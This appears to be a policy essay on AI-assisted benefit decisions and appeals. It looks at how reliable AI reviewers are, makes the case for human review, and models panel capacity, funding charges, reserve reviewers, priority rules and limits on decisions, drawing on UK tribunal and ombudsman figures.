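In the last row, the review achieves almost nothing, yet its overall accuracy would look impressive at about 95%. A reviewer that approved every decision without reading it would also be right 95% of the time. An agency should therefore test a reviewing model on decisions known to be wrong and on decisions known to be right, and report the two results separately.

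Using several different models helps catch more errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would increase with more systems.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in AI checks of clinical notes, and five types of remedy failed to fix it. In an experiment that study cites, doctors also missed many errors but caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. The software's weakness is serious for benefit decisions because files often lack a medical report or an employer's letter. A list of required facts,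 as in the Colorado study, gives the software something specific to look for, and a person can phone the claimant to ask about missing information.

A second model won't help much if it gets the same faulty information as the first. If both use an AI summary that omits an arrest, both are likely to rate the applicant as safe. The reviewing model should work from the original documents and, ideally, decide without seeing the first decision.

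### The right to a person

The main arguments for AI review are speed, cost and consistency. An appellant could get an answer the same day instead of waiting a year. Ho, Marcus and Ray expected AI to let agencies check every decision instead of a small sample. Having people check every decision would be unaffordable. Software could also reduce the wide differences between judges.

However, how strictly an AI system reviews appeals depends on which model the agency chooses. In *The Patent Lottery* (2026), two models scored the same 1,400 AI-written patent analyses for legal coherence. One gave an average of 4.79 out of 5 and the other 3.93, and their scores were only weakly correlated (0.31). If an agency uses one model for everyone, outcomes no longer depend on which judge an appellant is assigned, but that model's strictness affects every appellant.

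The first argument for human reviewers is that they can be held responsible. An official who signs a decision can explain it to a court and lose their job for negligence. Reviewing decisions also maintains skills that the agency will need when the software fails. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) warns that a welfare agency without enough human expertise is at the mercy of its AI system.

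People also want someone to hear them, which is partly why Marcus and colleagues defended hearings. A claimant who explains to a doctor on the panel why she can't work takes part in the decision in a way she couldn't by uploading a statement. But an official who spends four minutes on her file gives her no hearing and little accountability, so a right to human review is of little use without enough staff to provide it.

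One compromise is to let software allow an appeal but never dismiss one, so that nobody loses an appeal unless a person has considered it. In the original system, people bring 20,000 appeals against wrong refusals and 18,000 against correct ones. Suppose software allows half of the first group and, by mistake, 2% of the second. It would settle 10,360 appeals and leave 27,640 for human reviewers, 27% fewer than before. Of the appeals it allowed, 360 would be wrong approvals, and staff would have to check a random sample of its decisions to make sure that number wasn't growing.

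## Working out how much appeal capacity a system needs

If only a person may dismiss an appeal, then before an agency switches its software on, it has to work out how many people it needs. In this invented example, a large British benefits agency uses software that makes 10 million decisions a year.

### A worked example

The software refuses 20% of applicants, or 2 million a year, and 3% of them appeal, so the agency receives 60,000 appeals a year. If 15% of finished cases come back for another review, reviewers have to complete about 70,600 cases a year (60,000 divided by 0.85).

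Suppose a panel finishes five cases a day, close to the 5.05 disposals per sitting day that Rizzotti and Tomlinson calculated for UK social security appeals from 2021–22 to 2024–25. In 200 sitting days a panel completes 1,000 cases, so the agency needs 71 panels at full utilisation, or 83 at 85% utilisation, which leaves some time to work off a surge. If each panel has a judge, a doctor and a disability member, 83 panels require 249 people.

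As a formula, the number of panels is

$$P = \frac{N \times f \times p}{(1 - r) \times c \times d \times u}$$

where N is the number of decisions a year, f the refusal rate, p the appeal rate, r the share of finished cases that come back, c the cases a panel finishes in a day, d its sitting days and u the planned utilisation.

If the appeal rate triples to 9%, perhaps because chatbots make appeals easier to write, the agency receives 180,000 appeals and needs about 250 panels. If it has only 83 and uses them fully, they complete 83,000 cases, but 15% of those return, so only 70,550 appeals end for good. The backlog grows by about 109,000 in the first year, and someone who appeals at the end of that year waits behind about 19 months of work.

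Hiring more panels after a backlog has formed reduces it slowly. If 250 panels start at the beginning of the second year and sit every available day, they can settle 212,500 appeals a year while 180,000 new ones arrive. They would need more than three years to clear the first year's backlog.

### The inputs that matter most

The table varies one input at a time, holding the others constant. The ranges are rough guesses at the values an agency might encounter.

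| Input | Starting value | Range | Panels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal rate | 3% | 1% to 12% | 28 to 332 |
| Cases per panel per day | 5 | 6 to 2.5 | 69 to 166 |
| Refusal rate | 20% | 10% to 30% | 42 to 125 |
| Decisions a year | 10 million | 8 to 12 million | 66 to 100 |
| Share of cases that return | 15% | 5% to 30% | 74 to 101 |
| Utilisation | 85% | 95% to 75% | 74 to 94 |

The appeal rate matters most because it varies widely. American patients appeal fewer than 1% of denials in the public insurance marketplaces but nearly 12% in Medicare Advantage.

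The number of panels also depends on how long each case takes. UK tribunals finish 2.63 immigration cases per sitting day and 1.26 special educational needs cases. The agency would need 158 panels at the first rate and 330 at the second. The comparison is rough because, as Rizzotti and Tomlinson point out, tribunals record sitting days differently. The figures also count withdrawals and concessions as disposals, so each panel would finish fewer cases a day if fewer people withdrew. An agency should therefore time a sample of its own appeals before using another tribunal's figure.

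A random audit needs its own calculation. To estimate accuracy within 2 percentage points, the agency has to check about 864 approvals and 864 refusals. At three hours per check, that takes fewer than four full-time reviewers. If the agency installs a new version of the software every quarter and wants the same precision for each version, it needs about 15 reviewers.

These numbers stay the same when the appeal rate triples, but a manager with 109,000 appeals waiting will want to move auditors onto appeals. That is a good reason to give auditors a separate budget.

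### Making the decider pay

In many systems, one public body issues refusals and another pays for the appeals. The first can then double its refusals without considering whether the second can handle the extra appeals. Charging the first body gives it a financial reason to consider this, but the effect depends on what triggers the charge.

Suppose a panel costs £500,000 a year, including staff and premises. 83 panels would then cost £41.5 million a year. If the appeal rate tripled, the agency would need about £125 million.

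| The agency pays for | Charge | Income at a 3% appeal rate | Income at 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refusal | £20.75 | £41.5 million | £41.5 million |
| Each appeal | £692 | £41.5 million | £124.5 million |
| Each appeal it loses (half of them at first) | £1,383 | £41.5 million | £41.5 million if the extra appeals all fail |

Charging the decider only when it loses an appeal gives the reviewing body a financial interest in reversing decisions, though this looks like the fairest arrangement for the decider. Charging this way also brings in nothing for weak appeals, which still take reviewers' time.

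Councils in England (outside London) and Wales fund traffic appeals through a charge on each penalty notice. Their joint committee, PATROL (2026), collects the charge and uses it to fund an independent body, the Traffic Penalty Tribunal. Local Transport Today's *PATROL cuts PCN administration charges for councils* (2016) reported a cut in the charge from 45p to 40p a notice. In 2025–26 councils and other road authorities issued 14.0 million notices and paid in about £3.5 million, or 25p a notice. Drivers appealed 34,380 of these notices, or 0.25%.

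The Traffic Penalty Tribunal reports that it has no backlog and closed about 72% of cases within 28 days (*Annual Report 2025–26*, 2026). In May 2026 it had 2,439 notices awaiting a decision, or about four weeks of appeals.

The funding also kept up with the work, which an annual grant would not have done automatically. More councils began using cameras to enforce rules such as banned turns, and PATROL's income from the resulting notices was more than double the budgeted amount.

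Traffic appeals are much simpler than disability appeals, so this success may not transfer. Adjudicators decide about 80% of contested cases from written evidence, without a hearing, and can't take mitigating circumstances into account. The whole operation costs about £125 per registered appeal.

The charge shows little sign of making councils more careful. A council pays the same 25p whether it wins, loses or never faces an appeal. Drivers won 7,152 appeals in 2025–26, and councils had declined to contest 4,831 of them. Some of those drivers had sent new evidence, such as proof that they had sold the car, so the number doesn't show how many notices councils had issued carelessly.

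The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles British consumers' complaints about banks, insurers and lenders, charges firms for each complaint, a principle it called "polluter pays" in its *Plans and Budget Consultation 2025/26*. Under *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* (2026), a firm pays £680 per case after a £2,000 annual allowance, which covers nearly three cases. It normally pays even if the ombudsman finds that it did nothing wrong. Firms also pay an annual levy, set at £86 million in total.

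A £680 charge is large enough to change firms' behaviour. A lender that receives a £300 complaint it considers baseless can save £380 by paying the customer. These settlements are hard to count because they don't reach the ombudsman. From 2027/28 the service hopes to make the fee depend on how far a complaint goes. That would encourage firms to settle justified complaints early, which is welcome, but also to settle unjustified ones.

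Charging firms for complaints did not keep the number low. The Financial Ombudsman Service received 305,900 in 2024/25 and forecast about 210,000 for 2025/26. It attributes the expected fall to a regulator's compensation scheme for mis-sold car loans and to a new fee on professional representatives, companies that bring complaints for consumers. A representative now pays £260 if the firm wins and £80 if the consumer does, and the firm's fee drops to £500 when it wins such a case. The ombudsman expects complaints brought by representatives to fall from 38,200 to 13,500 in a year.

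The two changes came close together, so their effects are hard to separate, and some of the complaints that were no longer filed may have been valid. But companies that file in bulk pay the fee, while individuals can still complain for free. That makes it a better model for handling mass-produced appeals than the employment tribunal fees that the UK Supreme Court struck down.

A public agency might avoid charges by approving people who don't qualify. In Britain, benefit payments and a department's running costs come from separate budgets, so a manager short of staff money saves £20.75 by approving a doubtful claim and doesn't have to cover the benefit from the same budget. Suppose the invented agency turned 5% of its refusals into wrong approvals worth £3,000 a year each. It would save £2.1 million in charges and cost taxpayers £300 million a year.

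An audit of approvals should discourage this, but the sample above is too small to catch it. The 100,000 wrong approvals would raise the error rate among all approvals by just over 1 percentage point, which is within the 2-point margin of error. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 13,800 checks. Checking extra cases near the borderline, where wrong approvals are most likely, would take less work.

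A charge on each refusal, with a top-up when appeals exceed the forecast, seems the best compromise. It pays for capacity before the appeals arrive, and £20.75 is small compared with most benefits. The agency that pays should have no say in choosing the reviewers. Traffic adjudicators, for example, can take office only with the consent of the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts.

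### Reserve reviewers and uncertain forecasts

Any charge or staffing plan depends on a forecast of the appeal rate, and these forecasts are often inaccurate. The number of traffic notices that drivers appealed rose by 45% in 2021–22 and by 24% in 2023–24, then fell by 11% in 2025–26 even though authorities issued 2% more notices. At the Dartford river crossing east of London, notices fell by 19% and appeals by 39%. PATROL budgeted for a deficit of £217,000 that year and ended with a surplus of £580,000.

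Sudden jumps are even harder to plan for. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, according to *Flow-by-Flow*. The trade press linked the surge to AI drafting.

Both British bodies keep money in reserve. PATROL holds about £5.1 million, enough for 20 months at its current spending, and the ombudsman aims to hold enough for three to five months. But reserves don't add appeal capacity until someone has recruited and trained more reviewers. The Traffic Penalty Tribunal began recruiting in January 2026 and expected to train 11 new adjudicators in July. At a 9% appeal rate, a six-month delay would add about 55,000 appeals to the invented agency's backlog.

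Trained part-timers can respond to a rise in appeals much faster. All of the traffic tribunal's adjudicators work part-time, and 12 of the 22 also sit at London's equivalent tribunals. Suppose the invented agency has 200 part-time panels that each sit 40 days a year and together cover about half of its 16,600 sitting days. If they all agreed to sit 80 days, the agency could settle another 34,000 appeals a year. That would cover a rise in the appeal rate from 3% to 5.2%, but not a rise to 9%.

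The size of reserve worth keeping depends on how much harm waiting causes. Suppose an extra panel costs £100,000 a year to keep trained and available, and could settle 850 appeals in a busy year. If a year's delay does £500 of harm to each appellant, the panel would prevent £425,000 of harm in that year. The panel is worth keeping if the chance of needing it in any given year is at least 24%.

Reserve reviewers don't help when something other than staffing holds up the cases. The ombudsman expected to end 2025/26 with 92,900 unresolved motor finance complaints, largely because the courts and the regulator were still settling the rules, so more caseworkers could not have decided them.

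An agency can also rely less on its forecast by expanding slowly. If it gives the software a tenth of its decisions for one month, about 16,700 people will get refusals and about 500 will appeal. That is enough to estimate the appeal rate within about 0.3 percentage points, though the agency has to wait for the appeal deadline to pass. This pilot won't predict a campaign or a new chatbot that starts sending appeals a year later.

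The number of appeals received each month can provide that warning. At 5,000 appeals a month, chance alone moves the total by about 140 either way, and the 83 panels can hear about 5,880. The agency could agree in advance to call in its reserve when appeals exceed 5,300 for two months in a row. Waiting until the backlog shows up in average waiting times would delay the response by most of a year.

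### Priority by harm and urgency

When there are too few reviewers, some people have to wait, and taking appeals in order of arrival ignores how much waiting harms each person. Suppose that at the agency with 180,000 appeals and 83 panels, 20% of appellants have lost their only income and suffer £100 of harm for each week they wait, while the others suffer £10.

Taking urgent cases first reduces harm more than any other measure that requires no hiring. If panels take cases in the order they arrive, the 109,000 people waiting at the end of the year together suffer about £3.1 million of harm a week. If panels take urgent cases first, the figure falls to £1.1 million, because nearly everyone still waiting is in the less urgent group.

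Hearing urgent appeals first makes the others wait much longer. Urgent cases take up about half of the panels' capacity, so a less urgent appeal filed at the end of the year would take more than three years to reach a panel instead of 19 months. An agency can limit that wait by reserving some hearings for its oldest cases. Priority rules don't reduce the backlog, and a manager can use them to make a shortage of capacity look tolerable.

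Panels should also rank cases by weekly harm divided by the time each review takes, which is a standard result in queueing theory. If two appeals are equally urgent, the shorter one goes first. But deciding which cases get priority should not take long. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests assigning cases to fast lanes by the formal type of proceeding, such as urgent interim relief, rather than by reading the file. For benefits, the agency can use its own records to check whether it has stopped someone's only payment. That is safer than asking appellants to describe their hardship, since anyone can have a chatbot write a moving description.

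### Who bears the cost of waiting

Delay normally costs the appellant money and saves money for the decision-maker. Continuing a benefit until the appeal is over reverses this. The US Social Security Administration does so for many people whose disability payments it wants to stop because their health has improved. They have to ask for this within 10 days of getting the notice, and if they lose, the agency can demand the money back, though it may waive the debt.

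Suppose the invented agency keeps paying appellants £100 a week while they wait, appeals take 35 weeks, and 60% of appellants win. Each appellant receives £3,500 during the wait. The winners were entitled to that money anyway, so the cost is the £3,500 paid to each of the other 40%, an average of £1,400 per appeal. Over 60,000 appeals this comes to £84 million a year, about twice the cost of the 83 panels. Each week cut from the average wait saves £2.4 million a year, which gives the agency a strong reason to pay for more reviewers.

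Interest on late payments is a much weaker incentive. If the agency owes a successful appellant £3,500 that built up evenly over 35 weeks, interest at 8% a year adds only about £94.

Continued payments also encourage weak appeals, because someone with no chance of winning still gains £3,500 by filing. If this raised the appeal rate from 3% to 4%, the agency would need 111 panels instead of 83. Demanding the money back from everyone who loses would deter these appeals, but it would also deter people with good cases who can't risk a debt. Shorter waits reduce the incentive, since someone who will lose gains only £500 from a five-week appeal. Continued payments therefore work best in a system that already has enough reviewers to keep waits short.

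The measure also doesn't help first-time applicants, who have no existing payment to continue. Interim payments that begin only when the agency misses a deadline would help them. With a 20-week deadline, an applicant gets no money from a weak appeal if the agency decides on time, but an agency that takes 35 weeks makes interim payments for the last 15.

This follows the principle in Abiri's account of contestation that timelines should be short and public, and that silence should not count as a refusal. Under the new American immigration rule, by contrast, an appeal fails if the Board doesn't vote in time. Automatically granting overdue appeals would be just as crude, because with 109,000 appeals waiting, it would award benefits to many people who don't qualify. An interim payment leaves the final decision to a reviewer.

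### Capping reviewers' time

Quotas and default dismissals protect an institution from its caseload by cutting the time each case gets. *Flow-by-Flow* takes the opposite approach and fixes the time that reviewers spend, so that the caseload has to adjust. The proposal concerns patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where AI lets people submit far more than anyone can read. Its starting point is that review is meaningful only if

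$$V \times L \le C$$

where V is the number of submissions, L the reviewer time each one needs and C the reviewer time available. If V × L grows by a constant percentage each year while the institution adds a constant number of reviewers, the load eventually overtakes them. At 30% growth a year, doubling capacity delays this by only 2.6 years. The invented agency, which has 15% of its capacity to spare, would run out in about seven months.

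The design has three parts. A score estimates how much work a submission will make, using only things that software can count, such as pages and documents:

$$S = \prod_i \max(1, x_i)^{w_i}$$

Each x is a count divided by its typical value in past submissions, and each w is a weight that the institution estimates from its records of review time. If every weight is 1, a file with twice the usual number of pages and documents scores 4. A file with twice the usual pages but half the usual documents scores 2, because a lower-than-usual count doesn't offset a higher-than-usual one.

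The institution also caps review time, say at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work forward. It would use its own records to set the cap below the workload at which errors start to rise.

Ordinary submissions join the queue directly. Heavy ones, and those from people who have used up their allowance, have to take a slower route. In the paper's example, a person shows identification, waits at an office for two hours and gets a code that admits one submission. A file at eight times the threshold score would require a 16-hour wait. The route uses waits instead of fees because a wealthy company could easily afford a fee, but a thousand extra submissions would require a thousand separate waits.

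The cap guarantees that reviewers never exceed their hours, but the queue still grows without limit if newly admitted cases keep needing more time than the cap allows. With 83 panels and a 9% appeal rate, the invented agency's reviewers would stay within their hours while its backlog grew by 109,000 a year. To stop that growth, the institution has to admit fewer cases, and if demand keeps growing by a fixed percentage, the share it can admit falls towards zero.

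The paper's simulation compares this design with only adding reviewers. In the median run, load exceeded capacity after eight years with the design and after five with only more reviewers. By the tenth year, the institution still could not review half of all demand. The inputs are assumptions, since nobody has tried the full design. Most of the gain also disappears if people learn to game the score within about six years, which seems likely. After the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

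The slower route is a poor fit for appeals against refusals. A refused claimant usually files one appeal, so a per-person allowance would barely reduce the total. Someone with a complicated illness has a long file through no fault of their own and may be unable to spend 16 hours in an office. The paper accepts that such burdens fall hardest on people with the least, that limits are difficult to justify where access is a right, and that waiting in person only shows that the paper's conditions can be met.

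The cap is worth keeping because it stops a tribunal from handling a surge by spending only four minutes on each file. In mass adjudication, the agency generates the volume, and its software can issue another 100,000 refusals overnight, so it makes more sense to restrict the agency than the people it refuses.

### Limiting decisions when review is full

If D is the number of cases that reviewers can dispose of in a year, the backlog stays level only if

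$$\text{decisions} \le \frac{(1 - r) \times D}{f \times p}$$

If the panels can dispose of 83,000 cases a year, 15% of cases return, 20% of decisions are refusals and 9% of refusals are appealed, the agency can make about 3.9 million decisions a year before appeals exceed capacity. At the original 3% appeal rate, the limit would be 11.8 million, so high that the agency would never have noticed it. Making 3.9 million decisions would leave the panels fully booked, and reducing the number to 3.3 million would restore the 15% margin of spare capacity.

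Slower decisions hurt people too. Cutting 10 million decisions to 3.9 million would hold up 6.1 million, including about 4.9 million approvals. The agency would delay 44 approvals for each appeal it kept out of the queue. Limiting only refusals would avoid those delays. The agency could issue all 8 million approvals and about 784,000 refusals, leaving 1.2 million applicants without an answer. They can't appeal, and many will guess that the agency means to refuse them. A manager under this limit is also tempted to approve doubtful cases to clear them, as with a charge on refusals.

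When the UK Home Office slowed its asylum decisions, it issued fewer refusals that could be appealed. Rizzotti and Tomlinson show that this is why the tribunal wasn't overwhelmed when the appeal rate jumped in 2021 and 2022. Much of the work arrived later, once decisions sped up.

If the invented agency likewise holds back 1.2 million refusals for a year and then issues them all, 9% of the people refused will appeal. That makes about 109,000 appeals, the backlog that the limit was meant to prevent. A limit only delays appeals, so it needs an end date and a plan to add panels before then.

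The agency can also use the time to check the refusals it is holding. Suppose officials find enough mistakes to bring the refusal rate down to 18%, and clearer letters reduce the appeal rate from 9% to 6%. The same 83 panels could then support about 6.5 million decisions a year instead of 3.9 million. The agency would have to use the random audit to confirm that the extra approvals were correct. It could also check a sample of people who didn't appeal to find out whether the new letters had informed or merely discouraged them.
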